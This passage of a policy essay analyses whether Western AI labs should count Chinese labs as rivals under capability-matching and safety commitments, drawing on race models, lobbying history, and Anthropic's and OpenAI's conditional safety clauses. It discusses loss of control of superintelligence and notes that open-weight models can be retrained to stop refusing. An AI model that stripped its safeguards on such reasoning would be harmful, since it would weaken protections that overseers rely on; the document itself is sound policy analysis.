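Counting Chinese labs changes the ceiling only in the bottom row, where China is ahead, and even there the ceiling is 10 points below what the national aim requires. The pattern holds for other numbers, because whenever Chinese labs raise the ceiling, they raise it to C(China), and any lead requires a higher score. Matching is exactly enough only if g is zero, meaning that the country aims only for a tie.

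A lab that accepts Amodei's argument therefore has little reason to keep the rule. It should try to lead when America is behind or barely ahead. Such a lab would mislead the public if it said that it still follows a restraint rule and has merely clarified who its rivals are.

A lab could keep its matching promise and still add to its country's military strength, because the promise covers only public releases, while military strength depends on what a country has. It could train a model that scores 114, give it to the government and to people defending important computer systems, and sell the public nothing above 104. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 shows that restricted access can be useful. With access to the model, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in a single month than in all of 2025. Keeping the best model private would also give Chinese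 labs less to distil.

But Anthropic wants more than a secret lead. Its paper describes competition on four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. Intelligence comes first, but a country whose labs withhold their best models could lose on adoption and distribution to cheaper Chinese products. Such a lab would also have to fund its most expensive model from sales of a weaker one. The compromise works best for someone whose main concern is military, and it resembles what Gwern remembered Amodei describing in 2022.

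### When another American lab is already ahead

C(US) is the score of the best American model, whichever company made it. In the top row of the table, one American lab has already secured the national lead, so another can hold back without hurting the country's position. This case is realistic, since in February 2025 Amodei counted three to five American companies that could make models at or near the frontier, against one in China. o1 would have kept the United States level with R1 even if Anthropic had never made a reasoning model.

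Chhabra's testimony contains a partial answer. He told the senators that national security depends on competition among companies that can supply the armed forces with cutting-edge technology. A sole supplier could raise its prices, suffer a failed training run, or fall out with the government. Amodei has given another reason to want several strong labs, though he was not discussing this question. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he listed AI companies as a danger, after authoritarian governments, because of the power they could gain. A country that relied on one company for its lead would give that company a lot of power.

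These are sensible reasons for a second American lab to keep up with the American leader. The lab is already allowed to do that if its rivals are defined as OpenAI and Google, so adding DeepSeek contributes nothing. Counting DeepSeek as a rival matters to the national argument only if every American lab has fallen behind.

### What Amodei proposed at Davos

In January 2026, Amodei spoke alongside Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Amodei thought AI might surpass humans at everything within one or two years. Hassabis expected it to take five to ten, and said a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would need coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline, and asked why the companies couldn't slow down to it.

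"Well, you could just slow down," said the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*.

Amodei said they couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. But if the United States stopped selling China chips, he said, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, the question would be one of "competition between me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out.

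This version of the national argument allows for restraint later. Chinese labs are rivals for now, and Western labs can't safely slow down while they are close. Export controls push Chinese labs further back. Eventually the only companies near the frontier are ones that a Western government can regulate, and they can slow down together without losing to China. A lab with a matching rule would count Chinese labs as rivals today while lobbying for policies that made them irrelevant. If the policies worked, the lab wouldn't need to remove Chinese labs from its list of rivals, because they would no longer affect the ceiling.

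A lab could also help its country lead without racing. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding back its adversary, and that the more it accelerates, the less time it has to be careful. The *2028* paper asks governments to close the gaps in chip controls, deter distillation, and promote American AI abroad. These requests mostly avoid acceleration, and none requires Anthropic to release a stronger model than its competitors.

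Amodei spoke of himself and Hassabis, but the plan also depends on OpenAI, Meta and xAI slowing down, and any of them could profit by refusing. He had acknowledged in 2025 that companies differ in how well they keep their voluntary safety policies, and by June 2026 he wanted to rely more on law. He proposed that outside experts test every model above a certain size for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and that the government have the power to block unsafe ones. Such a law could hold all the American labs to the same safety standard, which a conversation between two chief executives could not do.

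The lead also has to be long enough to allow a pause for safety work. Amodei told ChinaTalk that with a two-year lead, America might use six months to make its systems safe. If China kept up its pace, 18 months of the lead would remain. With a 12-month lead, the bottom of Anthropic's target range, the same pause would use up half. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the actual lead was "at least several months", so a six-month pause then might have used up all of it.

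A government with a lead also may not want to use it to be more cautious. In September 2026 Amodei published another essay, arguing that the AI industry must slow itself down. President Trump played down calls for regulation and pointed to America's advantage over China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026). Opponents of regulation can argue that a small American lead leaves no time for it and that a large lead makes it unnecessary.

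Export controls had not yet removed Chinese labs from the competition either. At the time of the Davos meeting, Washington was willing to sell China some advanced chips. Its stance later hardened, but Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic was still warning in July that Chinese labs were closing the gap rapidly through distillation. A lab that had promised to slow down once China was out of the running would therefore not yet have had to do so.

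The controls may also make a wider agreement harder to reach. Amodei's September essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Anthropic argues that safety talks with China will go best when the United States is well ahead. That may be right, since a country that is behind has more reason to want the race stopped. But it also has reason to suspect that a pause would keep it behind. Three months after the essay, Amodei said he would support a verifiable global pause, which would need China's consent.

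## The view that counting Chinese labs turns restraint into a race

In 2017, four years before Anthropic was founded, Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen." Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, recalled the warning in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025. He thinks the danger has become far more pressing and faults Amodei for now wanting to win the race.

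People who still agree with Amodei's 2017 views have reasons not to count DeepSeek as a Western lab's rival. Most of them have written about governments racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) rather than labs matching each other's products, so their three arguments need some adapting. A lab with many rivals will rarely have to wait for one of them to go first. If labs in both countries treat each other's releases as permission to release their own models, every release allows another. And a lab that counts Chinese labs as rivals on the grounds that China is an enemy damages the trust that mutual restraint needs.

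### More rivals, less waiting

Suppose a lab has finished a model and must wait until some rival releases one as good. Each rival will get there at a random moment in the next 12 months, independently of the others. With k rivals, the average wait for the first one is

12 / (k + 1) months.

That is six months with one rival, three months with three, and less than a month with a dozen, so a lab that counts enough rivals has promised almost nothing.

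But this argument assumes that the added labs are as fast as the rivals already counted. Suppose a lab has three Western rivals, each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 12 months. The average wait for the first of them is three months. Adding a Chinese lab that runs six months behind them, and so arrives at a random time between month 6 and month 18, shortens that wait by about half a day. If the Chinese lab were as fast as the others, it would shorten the wait by 18 days. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how likely the Chinese labs are to be first.

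Slow rivals can still weaken the rule in practice, because the lab's own managers decide what counts as a match. More rivals means more releases, and a better chance of a benchmark result that managers can use to justify a launch. A company looking for an excuse could have used R1's tiny lead over o1 in competition mathematics. A lab could guard against this by announcing in advance which measure it will use.

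### When each release permits the next

Under a strict matching rule, two labs can't drive each other upwards by each treating the other's latest model as permission for its own. Suppose lab A's best public model scores 100, lab B's scores 97, and each has promised to release nothing better than the other's best. B may release a model that scores up to 100, but A may not improve on its own, and once B has caught up, neither lab may go higher. If every leading lab in both countries followed the rule and counted all the others, the frontier would stop moving.

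The spiral can happen only under a looser rule, such as the one Moskovitz remembered, which forbade only a meaningful advance. Suppose both labs are at 100 and neither considers a two-point advance meaningful. B releases a model at 102, A responds with one at 104, and after ten releases the frontier has reached 120, though neither lab ever went more than two points beyond the other.

Two American labs could do this to each other too, but Congress could stop them. It has no such power over DeepSeek.

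### The security dilemma

Most critics of the race worry more about fear than about permission. A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened. The second state arms in response, and the first takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both can end up less safe even though neither wanted a fight.

Amodei presents an American lead as a defence against an authoritarian power. The Chinese government has little reason to see it that way, especially since he has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority." Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warned that if China takes the threat of Western domination seriously, it may act pre-emptively. Triolo gives the example of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that American labs use. If Beijing thought those labs were close to human-level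 AI, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to turn the case for racing against itself. They grant its two main assumptions, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. A rational China would then see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival, and might attack or sabotage the project before it was finished. According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid this danger in only three ways:

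- China doesn't realise what is at stake, in which case it isn't racing and the United States needn't either.
- The United States keeps the project secret, which is unlikely when it needs enormous data centres.
- China thinks it can win, which means the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Even a country that got through all this could lose control of the system it had built. If it kept control, the few people in charge of it would have as decisive an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

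Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. They illustrate it with these payoffs, with the American one first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). With these numbers, holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman infer that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

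The most important figure is the 2 for racing alone. If it were 9, the United States would need to be at least 50% confident. If it were more than 10, racing would be better whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer that neither did. People who think a lone winner would be safe and dominant will put the number high, and people who expect war or loss of control will put it low. *The Manhattan Trap* includes a case where racing is rational for the United States because it thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't.

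Amodei's conditional support for a global pause fits the trust dilemma, so he disagrees with Katzke and Futerman mostly about how likely China is to hold back and how well anyone could check whether it was doing so. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

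This argument concerns a weapon that could defeat a nuclear power, and R1 was not such a weapon. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. A Western lab that matched DeepSeek's chatbot would give the Chinese military little to fear. The security dilemma becomes relevant when labs justify their releases as part of a national effort to dominate AI, or when models become dangerous enough to worry military leaders.

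### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how much safety competing teams would give up to be first to build a powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

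A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much skill matters. When µ is large, the most capable team usually wins anyway, so cutting corners helps little.

In the simplest case nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won regardless, which are 1/n of the total. The team will keep cutting corners until the gain and the cost are equal:

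(s × e)/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(e × n).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n).

If there are two teams, and µ and e both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With a third team, the safety level drops to 1/3 and the risk rises to 67%. Each team then wins less often, so it has less to lose from its own carelessness, but a shortcut improves its chances by just as much as before.

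Armstrong and colleagues also gave formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, they produce these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | Its own capability | 67% | 75% |
| 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 75% |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 33% |
| 0.5 | Its own capability | 56% | 63% |
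| 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% |

The risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak will gamble on safety to make up for it. When everybody's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a smaller lead leaves less room for caution. This is a problem for a matching rule because a lab can't match its rivals without knowing how good they are. But a public release shows only what a rival has finished, and labs can still hide what they are training.

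An extra team can reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 3.1% with three. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The number n includes every team that could win the race. DeepSeek would be one of them even if every Western lab ignored it, so the third team is not a reason to leave DeepSeek out of the count.

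Enmity is different because the labs and governments in a race can change it by how they regard each other. When teams know nothing, the risk depends only on the product of enmity and the number of teams, so doubling either is equally dangerous. In a two-team race with µ = 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from zero to 50%, while adding a third team at the lower enmity increases it only to 33%. The model therefore gives more support to the worry about naming an enemy than to the worry about long lists.

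The model is still very simple. All the teams are equally hostile to each other, there is only one prize, and there are no laws. Nobody has measured µ or e for real labs, so the percentages are useful only for comparing one case with another.

### Calling China the enemy

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking about one. Talk alone might encourage developers to cut corners on safety, or make conflict more likely, even if the other side was not racing.

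Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was blunter in a later book chapter, "The most dangerous fiction" (2026), where he wrote that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the chapter approvingly in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and add that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed. They also quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival, which would correspond to an enmity close to 1 in the 2013 model.

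Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gathers evidence on what China is actually doing. Its writer is working with Ó hÉigeartaigh on a paper about the subject. The Chinese government's main AI strategy, AI+, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence. The five-year plan from March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as any serious state project would need to. The Chinese lab Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

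This is good evidence about the government but weaker evidence about the labs, and a matching rule applies to labs. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build human-level AI. The blogger Scott Alexander also doubts that most Chinese leaders believe in superintelligence, but he names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as a notable exception. DeepSeek could reach a new capability first even if Beijing has no plan to win a race.

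There is less evidence that race talk has already damaged trust. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is a single anecdote, but it is believable because American opponents of regulation likewise point to China's ambitions.

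The model shows why trust would be worth having. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out what happens if one of two teams refuses to cut any corners, but it follows from their assumptions. With µ and e both 1 and no team knowing its capability, each team would normally choose a safety level of 1/2. If one team goes to complete safety and the other doesn't believe it, the careful team's chance of winning drops from 50% to 12.5%, and the risk of disaster only falls from 50% to 44%. If the other team does believe it, that team's best safety level rises to about 0.82. The risk of disaster is then about 12%, and the careful team wins a third of the time.

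A team that holds back but isn't believed gives up most of its chances of winning for very little extra safety. If its rival does believe it, the benefit is large, and the careful team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. A Western lab that describes China as an enemy to defeat will struggle to persuade Chinese labs that it is holding back, even if it is.

### How companies used the race argument

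Critics also distrust the race story because many of the people telling it had something to gain. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work.) One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

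A year later, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's mishandling of users' data, he warned that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted technologies such as facial recognition. Military suppliers made a similar argument. Palantir and Scale AI both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts in those years.

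From 2024 the argument was mostly about safety laws. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race with China, and its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. One of its aims was to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI.

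OpenAI's submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. It used the threat from China to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, and looser copyright limits on training data. Lawfare quotes a lobbyist who used the race to support a moratorium on state AI laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that America should beat China by out-innovating it rather than by imposing "European-style regulations" on developers. The paper calls the result of such arguments a "Regulation Sacrifice", and finds that the same framing has also reduced international agreements to toothless statements of principle. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, considers the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage.

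Companies have clearly used China to argue for things they wanted anyway, and the same argument has been used to support different policies. Officials under President Biden cited the race with China to justify keeping advanced chips from the country, while David Sacks, a White House adviser under President Trump, cited it to justify selling American chips abroad so that the world would run on American technology. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls and Nvidia wanted looser ones, and each position suited the company's business.

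The story could still be true, since a lobbyist can profit from a real danger. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has financed two of the think tanks that Transformer credits with shaping Biden's China policy. That link would probably soften Transformer's criticism rather than sharpen it.

This history is a reason to look at when a lab with a restraint rule names its Chinese rivals. A lab that lists them before it knows what they will release is probably describing a policy, but it deserves the suspicion that the intelligence official felt in 2017 if it first names them when it has a product ready to launch.

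### What safety would cost

Alexander accepts the idea of a race for the sake of argument and asks how much ground America would lose by taking safety seriously. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years.

The state laws that he discusses would make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone hack infrastructure or make biological weapons. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already do such testing on budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allows $25 million for a big company to do the same. He expects OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add a thousandth. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity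 would make the true cost about ten times higher, or 1%. He adds another 1% for what campaigners are likely to ask for next, such as outside audits. America's advantage would then shrink from 10 times to

10 / 1.02 ≈ 9.8 times.

If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, this costs America three to six days.

Selling chips to China would shrink America's lead far more than safety laws would. Alexander cites projections that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If advanced chips were sold openly, America would add only about twice as much. He finds it strange that some of the loudest opponents of safety laws, who say they fear losing to China, also support selling it chips.

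Safety laws might even help America compete. Rules that make labs protect their models from theft also keep out Chinese spies, and tracking chips for safety reasons would make smuggling harder. Alexander also thinks American caution could strengthen people in China who want their government to be careful.

Even if safety rules raised costs by 10% rather than the 2% he estimates, the lead would shrink by only two to four weeks. But he admits that many such rules together could decide a close race. Ten rules that each raised costs by 10% would multiply costs by 2.6 and use up about five to ten months of the lead.

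His argument works well for tests, security and published policies, but it doesn't show that a lab gives up little by following a capability rule. A lab that holds back a finished model for six months loses six months of sales, and perhaps customers. If it keeps training in private, though, its country loses little of the military lead that Alexander's opponents say they care about.

### A rival that nobody counts

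Defenders of matching reply that a race can exist whatever people call it, and that a lab still has to compete with a competitor it refuses to count. When R1 came out, people could download it whether or not Anthropic regarded DeepSeek as a rival. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, describe a related problem called the unilateralist's curse. When many developers could each build something dangerous, the least cautious of them decides what happens.

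This reply is correct that ignoring Chinese labs won't by itself make anyone safer. The model gives the same result because the number of teams stays the same. But it doesn't follow that a Western lab should release a matching AI model, since it can improve its security or warn its government without launching one.

People also disagree about who is racing whom. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the real race to human-level AI is among mostly American companies. If so, not counting Chinese labs as rivals would remove an excuse for racing but do little to slow the race, because the fastest companies would still count.

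Some people who accept that there is a race favor speeding it up. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before human-level AI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other's progress, and that getting through it quickly could make the world more stable. Speed might shorten that period, but it would also give each side less time to find out whether its systems are safe. Kreps's argument is about miscalculation between states rather than loss of control over AI.

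Much of the worry about trust depends on why a lab counts Chinese developers as rivals. A lab that counts any developer with a good enough public model, in any country, will treat DeepSeek as it treats OpenAI. This rule doesn't require calling China an enemy, and a Chinese lab could adopt it and count Anthropic. But if the lab counts DeepSeek because it thinks Beijing must not win, it will see a Chinese promise to slow down as a chance to pull ahead, and Chinese labs will have little reason to make one.

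## The view that Chinese labs count for safeguards but not for capability

A Western lab can change its precautions in response to a Chinese release without treating the release as permission to build or sell a more capable model. Suppose DeepSeek publishes the weights of a model that is very good at finding security flaws. A Western lab might help software companies fix those flaws, or guard its own models better against theft. It might also stop refusing some questions about hacking, since anyone could now get the answers from a model on their own computer.

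Anthropic and OpenAI have both published clauses of this kind. Anthropic's clauses refer to competitors and OpenAI's to other frontier developers, without naming a country, so a Chinese lab counts on the same terms as an American one. In one respect, Anthropic's clauses give Chinese labs more influence than the matching rule does. A lab that trails the frontier can free Anthropic from a promise to wait if the lab's safeguards are poor, whereas it has no effect under the matching rule.

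### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls this the policy's most significant update yet. Under the old version, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide the protections that a model's capability required.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep the filters meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, whatever other labs do. A Chinese open-weight model that gave such help freely would not entitle Anthropic to remove the filters.

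Competitors matter once a model is "highly capable", meaning roughly that it can do the work of AI researchers. Under the April 2026 wording, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for at most five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or soon will, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* narrowed this second test to exclude cases where AI tools are only keeping an otherwise slowing field at a steady pace.

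For highly capable models, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The developer would have to show that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. It would also have to show that its own insiders, up to the chief executive, could not misuse the model, and that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. Appendix A of the policy lists what it will do in three situations:

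- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release until it can make the strong argument, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. (Call this the lead clause.)
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make the strong argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell. (Call this the peer clause.)
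- Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has found a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match the improvement, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These commitments are worded the same in the July version. R1 would not have triggered either clause about delay, because it was nowhere near replacing a lab's research staff.

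### What one careless competitor changes

In a hypothetical case, Anthropic is due to have a highly capable model in January. OpenAI and Google will have theirs in March, with strong safeguards, and a Chinese lab will have one in June, with weak safeguards. Anthropic regards June as "soon".

If the Chinese lab doesn't count as a competitor, the peer clause applies, and Anthropic has to wait until its safeguards are as good as OpenAI's and Google's. If the Chinese lab does count, not every nearby competitor has strong safeguards, so the peer clause lapses and Anthropic may go ahead in January. The lead clause doesn't apply either, because OpenAI and Google are only two months behind.

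If the example includes neither OpenAI and Google nor the Chinese lab, Anthropic is alone in front and the lead clause requires it to delay. If the Chinese lab is added back, a careless competitor will soon have such a model, so Anthropic again has no duty to delay.

The general pattern comes from the logic of the two clauses. Let K be the set of competitors that have built a highly capable model or soon will. The lead clause applies only if K is empty, and the peer clause only if every member of K is careful. A single careless member makes both conditions false. The table gives the result for different kinds of Chinese lab:

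| The Chinese lab | Lead clause | Peer clause |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly far from the threshold | Applies if nobody else is close | Depends on the other competitors |
| Close, with strong safeguards | Does not apply | Applies if every other close competitor is also careful |
| Close, with weak safeguards | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Anthropic can't tell how close it is or how careful | Does not apply | Does not apply |

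The bottom row may matter most in practice. The lead clause requires "clear evidence" and the peer clause "strong evidence", so secrecy has the same effect as carelessness. A Chinese lab that publishes little about its training or its safeguards could stop both commitments from applying, even if it is not close to the threshold. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and says it will use its best judgement.

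Anthropic also has some freedom over which labs to count. Its introduction to the clauses refers to "other relevant AI developers", and it gives no number of months for "soon". Anthropic makes this judgement itself, even though it is the company that wants to release the model. It could decide that a Chinese lab half a year behind is not close enough to matter, and the lead clause might then still bind it.

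The clauses also give up more than necessary. In the January example, Anthropic could wait four months and still finish ahead of the careless lab. It would lose time against OpenAI and Google, but both would be careful, so the world would not be relying on Anthropic alone. A better clause might require Anthropic to delay while it was well ahead of every careless competitor, and to match the protections of the careful ones in the meantime.

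Some duties still apply when both clauses lapse. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because others are creating the danger anyway, it has to compare its models and protections with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to press for regulation. The decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the board's members, as well as from the chief executive and the officer who oversees the policy. These duties would make the decision more visible and slow it down somewhat, but they would not stop Anthropic from releasing a model whose risks it could not show to be contained.

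A careless Chinese lab can weaken the case for waiting, but it can also strengthen the case for protecting models from theft. Anthropic thinks developers should protect a highly capable model against the strongest plausible thief not bound by a credible safety regime. Labs inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats, but a Chinese lab outside it, or a government that might steal on that lab's behalf, is a reason for tighter security.

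### Why Anthropic made its promises conditional

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stops to add protections while others carry on without them, the least careful companies set the pace. The careful company also loses influence and some of its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It thinks a delay would achieve little in that situation, so it accepts that one careless lab can cancel its duty to delay.

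Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the old policy had done some things very well but also had perverse effects that could grow as AI became more capable. He was "affirmatively excited" about the new one, though he didn't think either policy could keep risks low on a voluntary basis. If he is right about that, people shouldn't judge the new policy by whether it guarantees safety, since the old one couldn't guarantee it either.

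The case against this view is that companies make promises for the moments when keeping them is hard. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed with *Time* magazine's description of the change as Anthropic dropping its flagship safety pledge. He complained that the company commits to safety only when it is in the lead, and otherwise promises to match careful competitors unless it tries and fails. That is a little too harsh on the peer clause, which requires Anthropic to delay until it catches up. The exception for failed efforts belongs to the commitment about adopting individual improvements. But the peer clause applies only when every close competitor is careful, which may be rare, so Mowshowitz's description could prove accurate in practice.

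Karnofsky had long been open about this kind of exception. In earlier writing he suggested that companies' early voluntary promises could include an "escape clause", letting a company drop its commitments if someone who didn't follow them was close to building a more capable model. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted this passage and said Karnofsky's own statements were fair in light of it, but complained that other Anthropic employees had not described the policy in conversations as conditional on what other companies did.

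The complaint resembles the one about Claude 3, since in both cases people remember a stronger promise than the company had written down. Anthropic had already stated in a footnote to its October 2024 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. But most people probably relied on what employees told them rather than the footnote, and the February rewrite made the exception central to the policy.

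Appendix A's escape condition is also easier to meet than the one Karnofsky had suggested. His example requires a careless developer to be close to overtaking the lab that made the promise. Appendix A only requires the developer to be close to the highly capable threshold, even if Anthropic passed it months ago. The difference is large for Chinese labs because they have mostly trailed American ones, and a clause like Karnofsky's would apply only if a Chinese lab threatened to take the lead.

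### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) deals with competitors more narrowly. It sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each of the three kinds of dangerous ability OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High for biology, for instance, if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI won't release a High model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

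If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the protections it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

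If Alibaba published an open-weight Qwen model that reached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI could reconsider its safeguards for biology but not for hacking. A rumour that Alibaba was about to finish such a model would not be enough, whereas Anthropic's clauses can lapse because of a forecast.

The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer does little to constrain OpenAI when that developer has released open weights. Anyone can retrain such a model to stop refusing, so almost any filter on a model that OpenAI hosts would be more protective. Most of the constraint therefore has to come from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that condition.

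R1 would not have met the clause's requirements either. In the same document, OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. R1 was only about as capable as o1, so it is very unlikely to have reached High.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because much of it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it rated its Astra model Critical for hacking in *Path to Astra*. It responded to that rating by requiring stronger safeguards.

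OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organises protections by stage: research, use by staff, and public release. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating the model. As access widens, it relies more on the model's behaviour and on filters. The stages depend on what OpenAI does with its own model rather than on what competitors have released. The April 2025 clause appears to remain OpenAI's latest published statement on competitors.

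### Marginal risk and gpt-oss

The marginal risk of a release depends on how many people would otherwise get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a Western model refuses 100 people who ask for help with a cyberattack, and 70 of them then get that help from a Chinese open-weight model. Removing the refusals would let 30 more people get help, or no more if all 100 would have got it from the Chinese model.

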